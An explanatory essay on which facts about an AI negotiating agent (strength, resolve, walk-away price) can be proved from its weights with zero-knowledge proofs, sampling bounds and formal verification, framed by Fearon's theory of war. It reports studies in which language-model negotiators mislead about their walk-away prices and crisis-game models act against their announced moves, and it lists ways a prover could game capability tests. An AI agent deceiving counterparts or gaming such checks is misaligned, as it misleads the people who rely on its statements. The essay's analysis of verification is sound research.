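# Which facts about an AI agent in a negotiation can be proved from its weights

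## Capability, resolve and walk-away points, and what a proof about weights is

An AI agent is a computer program, built around a trained neural network, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. It can write messages, use software tools and agree to terms, so it can negotiate. When two agents bargain over something that either side could instead try to take by force, in court or through a price war, each side knows its own strength, how much damage it would put up with and the worst deal it would accept, but can only guess these things about the other. A wrong guess can lead to a fight even when both sides would rather settle.

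People, firms and states have the same trouble, but neural networks differ from them in a way that might help. Everything a network computes follows from its architecture (the layout of its parts) and its weights (the numbers it acquired in training). An exact statement about the weights is either true or false, and cryptographers have found ways for a network's owner to prove some of these statements to an outsider without revealing the weights. How much this helps depends on which of the facts that matter in a bargain can be written as exact statements about weights, and which of those statements can be proved.

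### Why rational parties fight

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so they would do better to agree at the start on whatever division it ends in. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational leaders may fail to do so. The sides may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. Or they may be unable to bind themselves to a deal, so that one of them would go back on it later. Proofs about an agent bear most directly on the problem of private information.

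Suppose, for example, that A and B dispute a prize worth 100 to each. If they fight, A wins it with probability 0.6. Fighting costs A 15 and B 10, whoever wins. On average, a fight is worth 0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. These are their walk-away points, or what economists call reservation prices, the worst deal each would accept. B keeps whatever A does not get, so B will accept any split that gives A 70 or less. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives A between 45 and 70 to fighting.

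The width of the range, here 25, is always the sum of the two costs. If p is A's chance of winning, the prize is worth 1, and the costs are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, so it exists whenever fighting costs either side anything. Fearon assumes that there is one true chance of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize divides finely enough. He thought the last assumption less restrictive than it looks, since parties can nearly always add side payments or link one issue to another.

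A's walk-away point of 45 depends on both its capability and its resolve, meaning how much cost it is willing to bear rather than concede. Capability sets the odds, and resolve affects how heavily the costs weigh, because Fearon measures costs against what a side stands to gain. If A came to care twice as much about the prize while the expected damage stayed the same, that damage would weigh half as much, 7.5 on the scale of 100, and A's walk-away point would rise to 52.5 with no change in its capability.

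A's odds of winning and A's costs of fighting also affect the bargaining range differently. Raising A's odds from 0.6 to 0.7 moves both ends of the range, from 45–70 to 55–80, because B now expects to do worse in a fight as well. Cutting A's costs from 15 to 5 instead moves only A's end, which makes the range 55–70. A's walk-away point is 55 in both cases, so B could learn it and still not know how B itself would fare in a fight. B could also learn A's odds exactly and still not know A's walk-away point, because that depends on A's costs too.

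Now suppose B underestimates A's strength and believes that A's chance of winning is 0.4, which would make a fight worth 25 to A. If B can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, it may offer 26. A would rather fight, so it rejects the offer. B gets 30 on average from the fight, but would have kept 54 if it had offered 46.

A deal was still possible in that case because B, even with its mistaken estimate, would have given up as much as 50 to avoid a fight. If B's estimate of A's chance of winning drops below 0.35, there is no offer both sides would accept. Fearon gives an extreme example in which two sides can split $100 or fight at a cost of $20 each, and both are certain they would win, so neither will take less than $80.

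Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in arguing that rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same odds. So if two rational parties' estimates differ, at least one of them must know something the other does not.

A fight can also break out when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose B knows that A's chance of winning is 0.6 but does not know whether A's costs are 15 or 35. A's walk-away point is then either 45 or 25. A will accept an offer of 45 in either case, which leaves B with 55. An offer of 25 leaves B with 75 if A's costs are high, but leads to a fight worth 30 to B if they are low. The lower offer gives B more on average if B thinks the chance of high costs is above five in nine, so B can rationally risk war. Fearon proved more generally that, under broad conditions, a side that does not know its opponent's costs does best by making a demand that carries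 some chance of war.

Gartzke replied to Fearon in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why one particular war broke out is rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example, a B who puts A's chance at 0.4 may offer 26, but a more cautious B with the same belief could offer 46 and have peace. Removing private information therefore removes one possible cause of a fight, but a bargain with hidden facts might have ended peacefully anyway.

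### Why talk does not settle it

A cannot solve this problem by telling B that its chance is 0.6, because an A whose chance was only 0.4 would gain by claiming the same thing. If B believed the claim, it would raise its offer from 26 to 46. Both kinds of A therefore make the same announcement, and B learns nothing from it. In Fearon's model, when making an announcement does not itself lower a side's payoff, the other side makes the same demand whatever it hears (leaving aside cases where it picks its demand at random), and the risk of war does not change.

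He found the pattern in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere and had little effect. Three days earlier the German secretary of state had written to his ambassador in London to expect some "blustering" from St. Petersburg.

Sometimes a side would rather hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Had the Russians known this, they might have conceded more. But they had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. States can send more credible signals than talk, such as mobilising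 troops, which a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to do. Those signals tend to work by creating a real risk of war.

Language models, the networks behind most current AI agents, are no more reliable when they describe themselves. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five of them, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, haggle over cheap household goods. The prompt gave each agent its own walk-away price. GPT-5.2, itself one of the five, graded how truthfully the agents spoke about that price, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete candour even to their own disadvantage. When only one side knew both prices, that side's average score lay between 1.01 and 1.26, where 1 means misleading but technically true. When the researchers trained a smaller model to earn more from its deals, it became even less honest.

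The agents that lied gained surprisingly little from it. The better-informed side usually got the smaller share, and at least 97.5% of the trials ended in a deal. But the researchers had chosen prices that always left room for a deal, and both sides earned nothing if the negotiation failed. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent's statements about its walk-away price are unreliable, but weak evidence about how often this would lead to conflict.

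Statements of intent are somewhat more reliable, but not enough to rely on. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, the models announced a move and then privately chose one, and the two matched about 70% of the time.

Proof would avoid this problem, because an A with odds of 0.4 could not prove that its odds were 0.6. But revealing everything can be dangerous. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe a country that could avert a war with its neighbour by letting inspectors see how strong its army is. The inspectors would also find its weak point, where the neighbour could then strike. The country has no way to prove its strength without revealing the weak point too, so it keeps the inspectors out, and if the neighbour thinks it unlikely to be strong,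 the war happens.

### Predicates, cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

For a neural network such a way exists, at least in outline. A network is a fixed function. In the simplest kind, each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds further weights, passes each result through a fixed curve and hands the new list on to the next layer. Language models have more elaborate layers, but the same principle holds: with the same weights, the same input gives the same output. (A language model's output is a set of probabilities for the next piece of text, called a token. The program around the model usually draws one at random, and anyone who fixes the random numbers in advance makes the whole text repeatable.)

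A predicate of the weights is an exact statement that is true or false of a given set of weights, such as "This network has 8 billion weights". "This network is strong" does not qualify until someone specifies a test. "A would win 60% of fights against B" does not qualify either, because it also depends on B, the ground they fight over and each side's hardware. The nearest predicate might be "A's network wins at least 600 of these 1,000 simulated fights". A can hope to prove that, but a proof about weights cannot show whether the simulations resemble the real fight.

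To prove a predicate without showing the weights, A needs two tools. The first is a cryptographic commitment, a short value that A publishes and that fixes the weights without revealing them. According to *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), the commitment must be hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything about the weights from it, and binding, meaning that A cannot later find different weights that match it. Without binding, A could prove something about a strong network and quietly substitute a weak one each time B asked a new question.

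The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of an RSA key, which is used for digital signatures. The key is a large number N formed by multiplying two secret primes. The owner could prove that N is a valid key by revealing the primes, but anyone who learned them could forge the owner's signature. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can show that suitable primes exist, and that the owner knows them, while keeping them secret. Cryptographers call the secret information that makes the statement true the witness. When the statement is about a neural network, the witness includes the weights.

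Such a proof has to meet three conditions. An honest prover can convince the checker of a true statement (completeness). A dishonest prover with limited computing power has only a negligible chance of convincing the checker of a false one (soundness). The checker learns nothing except that the statement is true (zero knowledge). This is slightly weaker than a proof in mathematics, but the difference is too small to matter in a bargain.

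A zero-knowledge proof hides the evidence for a claim, but A must already have that evidence, called a witness, to build the proof. A could instead give the witness to B to check directly. So if A can't prove a claim openly, A can't prove it in zero knowledge either.

PANDA, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, proves that a classifier gives the same answer for every input close to a chosen one. The owner first runs CROWN, an ordinary checking algorithm that uses the weights directly to calculate how far the outputs could move. If they cannot move far enough to change the answer, PANDA turns that result into a zero-knowledge proof. For a network of 2.9 million weights, this takes five minutes, and checking the proof takes ten seconds. But CROWN tends to overestimate how far the outputs could move. If the overestimate is too large, the owner has no result to turn into a proof, even when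 the network would give the same answer for all of those inputs.

### Four forms of claim

What A can prove therefore depends on what A could show openly, which varies a good deal with the logical form of the claim.

| Form of the claim | A claim of this form that A might make to B |
|---|---|
| A fact written in the weights themselves | A's network has no more than 8 billion weights. |
| "There is an input such that …" | There is a prompt on which A's network produces a winning plan for a certain war game. |
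| "On average over these inputs …" | A's network wins at least 600 of these 1,000 simulated fights. |
| "For every input …" | Whatever B writes, A's network never accepts a share below 45. |

Anyone who can see the architecture can count the weights, and the number is often not secret. For example, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that lets a company prove that an answer came from a particular model. The cryptographic commitment covers the weights and the intermediate results, but the architecture stays public. A claim about size might reassure B if it fears it is facing a very large model, but it doesn't show what a network of that size can do.

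One example is enough to prove that some input exists. A finds the prompt, runs the network on it once and proves that the run was genuine. It does not matter how A found the prompt or how many others failed first. A could withhold a working prompt, but it could not produce one that does not exist. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) presents a general framework in which a designer sets rules for an AI agent and may obtain evidence about its private traits. There too, the agent can hide a capability it has but cannot fake one it lacks.

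Computing an average over a fixed list takes one run per entry, plus arithmetic. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a protocol for proving such an average for language models. Once the owner has cryptographically committed to the weights, it cannot claim a score that those weights do not attain on a public set of texts. The proof covers only the listed texts. To extend such a result to fights that nobody has simulated, B needs statistics and some confidence that A did not train its network on the list.

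A cannot practically prove a claim about every input by running the network on each one. If B's message can be 50 tokens long and there are 100,000 possible tokens, B could send 10^250 different messages, and A's network might accept a bad deal on just one of them. A would need an argument that starts from the weights and covers all the messages at once. PANDA gives an argument of this kind, but for a much smaller network and only for inputs very close to a given input.

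In the running example, A's strength fits the third form fairly well, as a score that stands in for the probability of 0.6. Its walk-away point of 45 involves two claims of the fourth form. The first is that A's network refuses every share below 45, however B argues, and the second is that it accepts shares above 45 when nothing better is on offer. A would be glad to prove the first claim. The second is at least as useful to B, because it would tell B how little it could safely give. Resolve has no obvious form of its own. It shows in which deals A turns down and how long A keeps fighting, so a claim about resolve tends to become a claim about behaviour across many situations.

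### The weights and the agent

B will be dealing with an agent, meaning the whole deployed system of weights, prompt, tools, surrounding program and the decoding settings that govern how the program picks each token. Changing any of the other parts can change what the agent does even if the weights stay the same. For example, a network that is poor at long multiplication becomes good at it with a calculator. A walk-away price may be just a line of text in the prompt. The bargaining prompt in *Who Should Know What?* (2026) has blanks for the seller's private cost and the buyer's private value, which the experimenters fill in.

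An agent's apparent resolve can depend on how its task is worded. Payne simulated crises and measured how far each side escalated on a scale that ends at 1,000, full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in the scenarios without a deadline and 900 in those with one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase. The model was the same throughout, so an opponent who had inspected its weights before the game would still have needed to know the scenario to predict how far it would escalate.

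A can partly solve this by extending the cryptographic commitment to the prompt and decoding settings, then proving its claim about the weights and prompt together. B also needs some assurance that this is the agent it is negotiating with, and that the agent has no extra tools or second model. Leaving the prompt out of the proof is usually harmless when the claim is about what A can do, because A can still use the prompt that worked. A claim that A will never accept less than 45 is more fragile, because a later prompt could change that.

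Clifton poses the hardest part of this as an open question in the essay *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* The essay is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series on conflict between future AI systems of very general ability. Suppose an agent has an explicitly specified utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the agent wants it. How hard would it be for the agent to prove "how much my utility function values conflict relative to peace"?

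If the function were written out as a formula, B might only have to read two numbers from it. A trained network comes with no such formula, and it is unclear whether its weights contain anything that serves as one. Clifton, who has whole civilisations of advanced AI in mind, also raises the possibility that a party's willingness to fight depends on too many things for any short description to capture. The only way to find out would then be to simulate what that party would do in many hypothetical situations, which would take a great deal of computation.

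## Proving what an agent can do

Capability is easier to prove than willingness to fight, because A can demonstrate it. Even one win in a simulated fight shows that A can do at least that much, which is a lower bound on its capability. A can get a lower bound by showing a single run, by scoring the network on a random sample of tasks, or by working out from the weights how well the network must do.

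### A single run

To show B a run, A first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights, prompt and decoding settings. B then names a task, such as a simulated fight with given forces and terrain. A runs the network on that task and proves in zero knowledge that these weights, with this prompt and this task, produce the output that B sees.

South, Camuto and colleagues gave an early demonstration that works for many kinds of model in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024). Their software turns a network into a list of equations. The owner runs the network as usual, records the values, and later proves that they satisfy the equations, so the answer doesn't have to wait for the proof. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that lets B tell whether two proofs concern the same network. For a language model with only 250,000 weights,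 the proof took 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to make and under three seconds to check. Such a model needs a separate proof for every token it writes.

Provers have since become far faster. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proves a 4,096-token run of a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, but does not hide the weights. It reports that Anthropic's system FlashProve hides the weights and handles a 400-billion-weight model at about 111 tokens a second.

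A proof needs exact arithmetic, but language models normally compute with rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the other requests the chip is handling at the time. The owner therefore first converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers. Solberg's whole-number version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard collection of text. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that the proof is then about a stand-in that the company does not run. The objection is serious for a customer who wants to know which model answered a question. It matters less here, because A can use the whole-number version if it has to, so A can do whatever that version can do.

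Faster methods check only random parts of a run. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* follows a few random paths from the output back to the input. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the formal guarantee applies only if the owner swaps in a model that behaves very differently from the right one. Song's system also relies on sampling, and at its default settings a company could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song designed it to catch companies that quietly serve a cheaper model, and it may do that well. But in a war game, a few moves from a stronger player can turn a loss into a win, so a proof of capability has to cover the whole run.

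The same goes for the agent's tools, since one of them could be a human expert who supplies the answer but won't be available in a real conflict.

### How a true proof can mislead

B may learn almost nothing about A's strength from a sound proof of a run if A knew the task before publishing the cryptographic commitment. A could have trained its network on that one task until it won, or written a winning plan into the prompt for the network to repeat. B should therefore name the task after the commitment is published, when A can no longer change the weights or the prompt.

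Even then, A may have seen the task before. If B picks from a public list of 1,000 war games, A could have trained on all of them, and its network might win those from memory but lose an unfamiliar one. South and colleagues suggest keeping test tasks off the internet and having a company or regulator run the test. Whoever holds the tasks could publish a hash of them in advance, so that nobody could swap in tasks that favour one side. A program could also generate new tasks at random from so many possibilities that nobody could prepare for a useful share of them.

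A could also choose which examples to show. A network that wins one fight in a hundred will almost certainly win at least one out of 500, and A could show only that win. Within a single task, A could likewise rerun the model with fresh random numbers until it produces a good answer. Solberg's system prevents this by deriving the random numbers from a value that the person asking the question supplies.

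So B should choose both the task and the random numbers after the cryptographic commitment. Even then, one success proves little. A network that solves only 1% of tasks would pass one time in a hundred, so B can be 99% confident only that the success rate is at least 1%. Ten successes out of ten would raise that minimum to 63%, because a network that solves 63% of tasks has about a 1% chance of solving ten in a row.

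### A score on random tasks

A real network will fail on some tasks, so B needs a rule that also covers mixed results. Suppose B draws 1,000 tasks at random from a large pool, and A's network solves 700 of them. The score is 0.7, but the network's true success rate, its average over the whole pool, could be lower if the draw happened to favor tasks it can solve.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how much luck can explain. Let μ be the true success rate and S the average score on n random tasks. Then for any t above zero,

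P(S − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

The left side is the chance that the score exceeds the true rate by t or more. For 99% confidence, B sets the right side to 0.01. With n = 1,000, this gives t = √(ln 100 / 2,000), or about 0.048. Subtracting t from the score of 0.7 gives 0.652. If the true rate were below 0.652, the network would have had at most a 1% chance of solving 700 tasks or more, so B can be 99% confident that the true rate is at least 0.652.

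The inequality requires that B draw the tasks independently from the same pool, that each score lie between 0 and 1, and that both sides fix the number of tasks in advance. A must also fix the agent before the draw, and the agent must not change during the test. Nothing else about the network matters, including its size, how A trained it, and whether A built it to deceive B, because the only randomness in the calculation comes from B's draw.

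Hoeffding's inequality also works when tasks are given partial marks. When each task is simply won or lost, it gives a slightly looser bound than necessary, and an exact calculation would give about 0.665. B needs four times as many tasks to halve the margin.

A could try to get around the test by redrawing the tasks. Each draw gives a weak network up to a 1% chance of passing as better than it is, so if A can abandon any draw that looks hard, 50 draws give the network up to a 40% chance. B should therefore count every task that A refuses as a failure. A could also enter many networks and show only the best result. This is less of a problem if B knows how many networks A entered. For 1,000 networks, B divides the 1% by 1,000, which lowers the bound from 0.652 to 0.624.

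Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token run would cost 6.4 cents, so 1,000 proofs would cost $64 and take a single chip about 26 hours. These proofs do not hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights completely. Long games would also cost much more to prove than short questions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists proving times of roughly 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token across published systems, so proving one game in which the agent writes a million tokens would take between six hours and ten days.

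A may not want B to see 1,000 of its war plans. South and colleagues describe a second proof that checks all the individual proofs and reveals only the final score. This would help the country in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, which had a weak point to hide. But the second proof becomes much harder when the answers have to be run before they can be marked. In South and colleagues' example of a programming test, the proof must cover running the code that the model wrote. For war plans, it would have to cover running the war simulator.

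### Bounds from the weights

A score based on sampled tasks always leaves some chance of error, and B has to take part in the test or trust whoever draws the tasks. A could avoid both problems by deducing from the weights how often the network is right across all possible inputs.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers (the architecture behind language models). They trained each one from a different random start to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights and 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

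Each of their proofs consists of a program that reads the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any network with this architecture, the number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Once B accepts the argument, A only has to run the program on its own weights, and the record of that run is the certificate.

The simplest such program runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2^47 operations. To reduce that number, the researchers used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's weights which algorithm it carries out. They found that these networks give more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that gets the most. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the input is 12, 40, 41, 7, then 41 gets 3.4 times as much attention as 40, 12 and 7 get almost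 none, and the network outputs 41.

This explanation lets the program skip most of the inputs. In that example, 41 is the largest number and 7 comes last, a position that has a special role in the network. The numbers 12 and 40 are possible distractions. Their combined effect is a weighted average of their separate effects, so it can't be worse than that of the more harmful one alone. If the network is right with 12 as the only distraction and with 40 as the only distraction, it must also be right on the original input. The program therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

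The researchers built 102 proof strategies: the exhaustive one, the cubic one and 100 shorter variants. The best of the variants listed here groups all the distracting numbers that are well below the largest number and assumes the worst case for the whole group, instead of checking each number separately.

| What the program does | Operations | Proved accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
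| Runs the network on every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Checks sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 0.9531 |
| Also groups the smaller numbers and assumes the worst | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 0.702 |
| The same, without a trick for adding up worst cases | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 0.349 |

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The proved figure falls because each program counts an input as wrong unless it can show that the network gets it right. When two quantities depend on the same number, adding their separate worst cases assumes that this number can have two different values at once, which makes the total more pessimistic than necessary. The trick missing from the last row reduces this common problem by moving most of the shared part into one of the two quantities before taking the worst cases.

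For these networks, sampling does about as well as the cubic proof. If a network scores 0.9992 on 1,000 random inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.951 with 99% confidence. The cubic proof gives a lower bound of 0.9531 with certainty, and A could show the same certificate to anyone without drawing new inputs each time. This advantage is modest for the amount of work the proof takes.

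### Why noise ruins short proofs

The explanation of these networks is very good but incomplete. The table of numbers that governs attention has one dominant pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. The rest looks like noise and barely affects the answers, but a proof has to show that its effect is small.

The network stores this table as four smaller ones, which multiply together to produce it. A short proof would replace each of the four with its main pattern plus a small error, then work out how large the error in the product could be. Because the program doesn't calculate how the errors interact, its limit has to cover the most harmful combination possible. Gross and colleagues found that this limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful about accuracy. Multiplying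 the tables out in full would avoid the problem, but the proof was supposed to replace that long calculation.

The limit a proof places on a network's error can be far larger than the actual error. If 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their total is usually around 100 in size, because most of them cancel. Without an explanation of why they cancel, a proof has to use the worst case, which is 10,000. In a network with many layers, an exaggerated limit on the error in one layer feeds into the next, where it can grow again. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

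They repeated the experiment on 604 more networks, with lists of other lengths. All had a single attention layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. Solberg's model has 64 layers and nearly four million times as many weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, still consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations of networks. They mention two studies that gave incompatible but seemingly valid accounts of how the same model solved a task. A proof can help in such cases because an explanation that fits the network poorly tends to give a weaker bound. This is a reason to test explanations with compact proofs, but it doesn't solve the problem of noise in large models.

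### Estimates without sampling

To get around the noise, Gross and colleagues suggested assuming that errors behave typically instead of as badly as possible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their study, has since pursued this idea. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. It holds that every architecture has an estimator that can use a network's weights and a short explanation of their structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling with the same amount of computing. If the outputs have variance V, the average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V/N, which is the error the estimator has to match.

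The estimator also has to be "mechanistic". ARC has no formal definition of this, but the idea is that the estimate must never depend on the assumption that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs that someone tries. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. If there was reason to expect an average of 0, a mechanistic estimator would count those hundred inputs as 1 but keep its estimate of 0 for the others, unless the explanation justified changing it.

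This strictness helps when the event is rare. Suppose a disaster requires three independent faults, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this can measure each fault separately, using a few million runs in total, and multiply the results to get one in 10^18. Observing a disaster directly would take about 10^18 runs.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for one class of network. An MLP is the simplest kind of layered network. Their method starts from a statistical description of the inputs, including averages, variances and measures of how several values vary together, and calculates how each layer changes that description. On networks with four hidden layers, each 256 numbers wide, it was about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. With two hidden layers, it was around 1,000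 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

It also worked well for rare events. Using as much compute as 5,695 ordinary runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. Sampling with the same amount of compute would usually produce no such events.

These networks have about 330,000 weights, roughly forty times as many as the networks of Gross and colleagues, but the weights are random and untrained. Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a complete solution, on networks with two layers of weights in which only the second layer was trained.

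Even a very accurate estimate would not be a proof. Wu and colleagues proved a guarantee about the average error over randomly chosen weights, which allows large errors for some networks. A chose its weights, and might have chosen them because the estimator overrates them. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this weakness because the randomness comes from the tasks B draws. The programs of Gross and colleagues also avoid it, because they never overstate the accuracy of any network with the right architecture.

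*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that such estimators rely on chains of unproved assumptions and can perform terribly when an assumption fails. The hope is that a better explanation of the network would then correct the estimate. In a negotiation, however, A would supply the explanation, and ARC does not require the estimator to check whether the explanation is true.

The same researcher points out that an owner might be able to scramble a network so thoroughly that its weights reveal nothing beyond what anyone could learn by running it. ARC proposes watching the training and recording structure as it forms. That may suit a company checking its own model, but B will rarely have watched A's training. A could still give a valid zero-knowledge proof that an estimator returns 0.7 for its weights, but this wouldn't show that the estimate is accurate.

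### The same methods give upper bounds when the inputs are fixed

Proving that an average score is low is no harder in principle than proving that it is high, because each method that proves a lower bound can also prove an upper bound. Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, so 700 successes in 1,000 tasks also show, with 99% confidence, that the true rate is at most 0.748. The framework of Gross and colleagues for compact proofs allows any exact scoring rule, so a program could give one point for each wrong answer. If it proves that the network gets at least 20% of the inputs wrong, then the network gets at most 80% right.

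The difficulty is that the network's score depends on the prompt. Let s(q) be its average score on the tasks when A uses prompt q. The network's ability depends on the highest value of s(q) over all the prompts A might use. A proof that s(q) is at least 0.652 for one prompt also proves that the highest value is at least 0.652. But a proof that s(q) is at most 0.748 for one prompt doesn't limit the highest value, because another prompt might still score 0.95. B would need an upper bound that holds for the best prompt A might use, since A could show B a mediocre prompt and keep a better one for the fight.

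### The odds in a contest

In the running example, A's 0.6 chance of winning depends on B as much as on A, so A cannot prove it from its weights alone. A could test its network against a standard opponent and prove the score, but B would still have to guess its own chances against A.

That guess can go wrong even if both sides take the same test. Suppose three agents' performance varies like the roll of a die, and the higher number wins. A rolls 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B rolls 1, 6 or 8, and the standard opponent rolls 3, 5 or 7. All three average 5. B beats the standard opponent in five of the nine pairs of rolls, while A beats it in only four. But A beats B in five of nine pairs, so B would be wrong to conclude from the test that it is the stronger of the two.

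Wu and colleagues note that, if their broad conjecture is true, it should be possible to estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and about the strengths and weaknesses of different strategies. This estimate would still require information about both networks.

A and B could instead play each other. Each would publish a cryptographic commitment to its network, play 1,000 simulated fights and prove that every move came from that network. If the fights are independent and A wins 650, then by Hoeffding's inequality both sides can be 99% confident that this version of A beats this version of B at least 60% of the time. They would then have the same estimate of the odds in the simulator. If they also agree that the simulator resembles the real fight, this removes one of Fearon's causes of war.

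The result would hold only for the two agents that played. B could study A's moves and retrain its network to become a harder opponent. B could also have hidden its strength from the start, as Japan did before its 1904 war with Russia, by using a prompt that makes its network play cautiously. In a fight without draws, A's chance of winning is one minus B's. To prove that it would win at least 60% of the time against the best agent B could field, A would therefore have to prove that no agent B could field would win more than 40% of the time.

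## Proving how a network behaves on every input

To prove that its network refuses every share below 45, A needs an argument from the weights that covers ranges of inputs at once. Computer scientists call this verification. A network with two hidden units is enough to show how this works and why it gets difficult.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a tiny network reads an offer o, the share of a prize of 100 that A would get. Each hidden unit does a small sum and passes the result through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

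h₁ = max(0, o − 50)

h₂ = max(0, 60 − o)

s = h₁ + h₂ − 12

The network accepts an offer if the score s is positive. A wants to prove that the network rejects every offer o from 50 to 60. On that range, h₁ is o − 50 and h₂ is 60 − o. They always add up to 10, so the score is −2 and the network rejects every offer in the range.

The simplest automatic method tracks only the range of each number. As o goes from 50 to 60, h₁ and h₂ each stay between 0 and 10. The method therefore gives an upper bound on s of 10 + 10 − 12 = 8, which does not rule out that the network accepts. The bound is too high because h₁ reaches 10 only when the offer is 60, while h₂ reaches 10 only when it is 50. The short proofs of Gross and colleagues lost accuracy in the same way.

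A can get a better bound by cutting the range into pieces. For offers from 50 to 52, h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ is at most 10, so s is at most 0. For offers from 52 to 54, the limits are 4 and 8, and s is again at most 0. The bound on a piece of width w is w − 2, so a width of 2 is just narrow enough. With five such pieces, A can prove that the network rejects the whole range.

Checking five pieces takes little computation, but this network has only one input. If A has to cut the range of each of d inputs into five, there are 5^d pieces to check. Ten inputs give nearly ten million pieces, and a small image of 28 by 28 pixels gives about 10^548.

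A could also split the range of offers at the points where a unit switches on or off. Below 50 the score is 48 − o, between 50 and 60 it is −2, and above 60 it is o − 62. The score is a straight line on each stretch, so A only has to check it at the ends. This proves that the network rejects offers from 48 to 62 and accepts all others. For example, it accepts 40 but rejects 55, although 55 is the better offer. But a network with n units can have up to 2^n combinations of units switched on and off, so this method also becomes impractical for large networks.

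### Passing straight lines through the layers

CROWN, the checking algorithm that the PANDA system builds on, often needs no cutting because it tracks how each number depends on the input. For offers from 50 to 60, it records that h₁ is at most o − 50 and h₂ is at most 60 − o. When it adds these bounds, o cancels out, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 10 and s is at most −2.

This example is easy because both units stay switched on over the whole range. If the input z to a ReLU can be anything from −10 to 10, the ReLU bends in the middle of the range and no single line matches it, so CROWN bounds it with two lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, which gives 5 + z/2. The lower line is either 0 or z, since the ReLU is never below either. At z = 0 the upper line gives 5, although the ReLU gives 0.

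In a network with many layers, CROWN works backwards from the score. Zhong and colleagues describe the procedure, which for an upper bound goes as follows:

1. Write the score as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output by its upper line if its weight is positive, and by its lower line if its weight is negative, because multiplying by a negative number turns an underestimate into an overestimate.
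3. Each line depends on the number going into that unit. Write this number as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat until only the network's own inputs are left.
5. For each input, fill in whichever end of its allowed range makes the bound largest.

To draw the lines, CROWN needs the range of each unit's input. It finds these ranges by running the same procedure one layer at a time, starting with the first. With m layers of n units each, the computation grows as m²n³, which is manageable even for fairly large networks.

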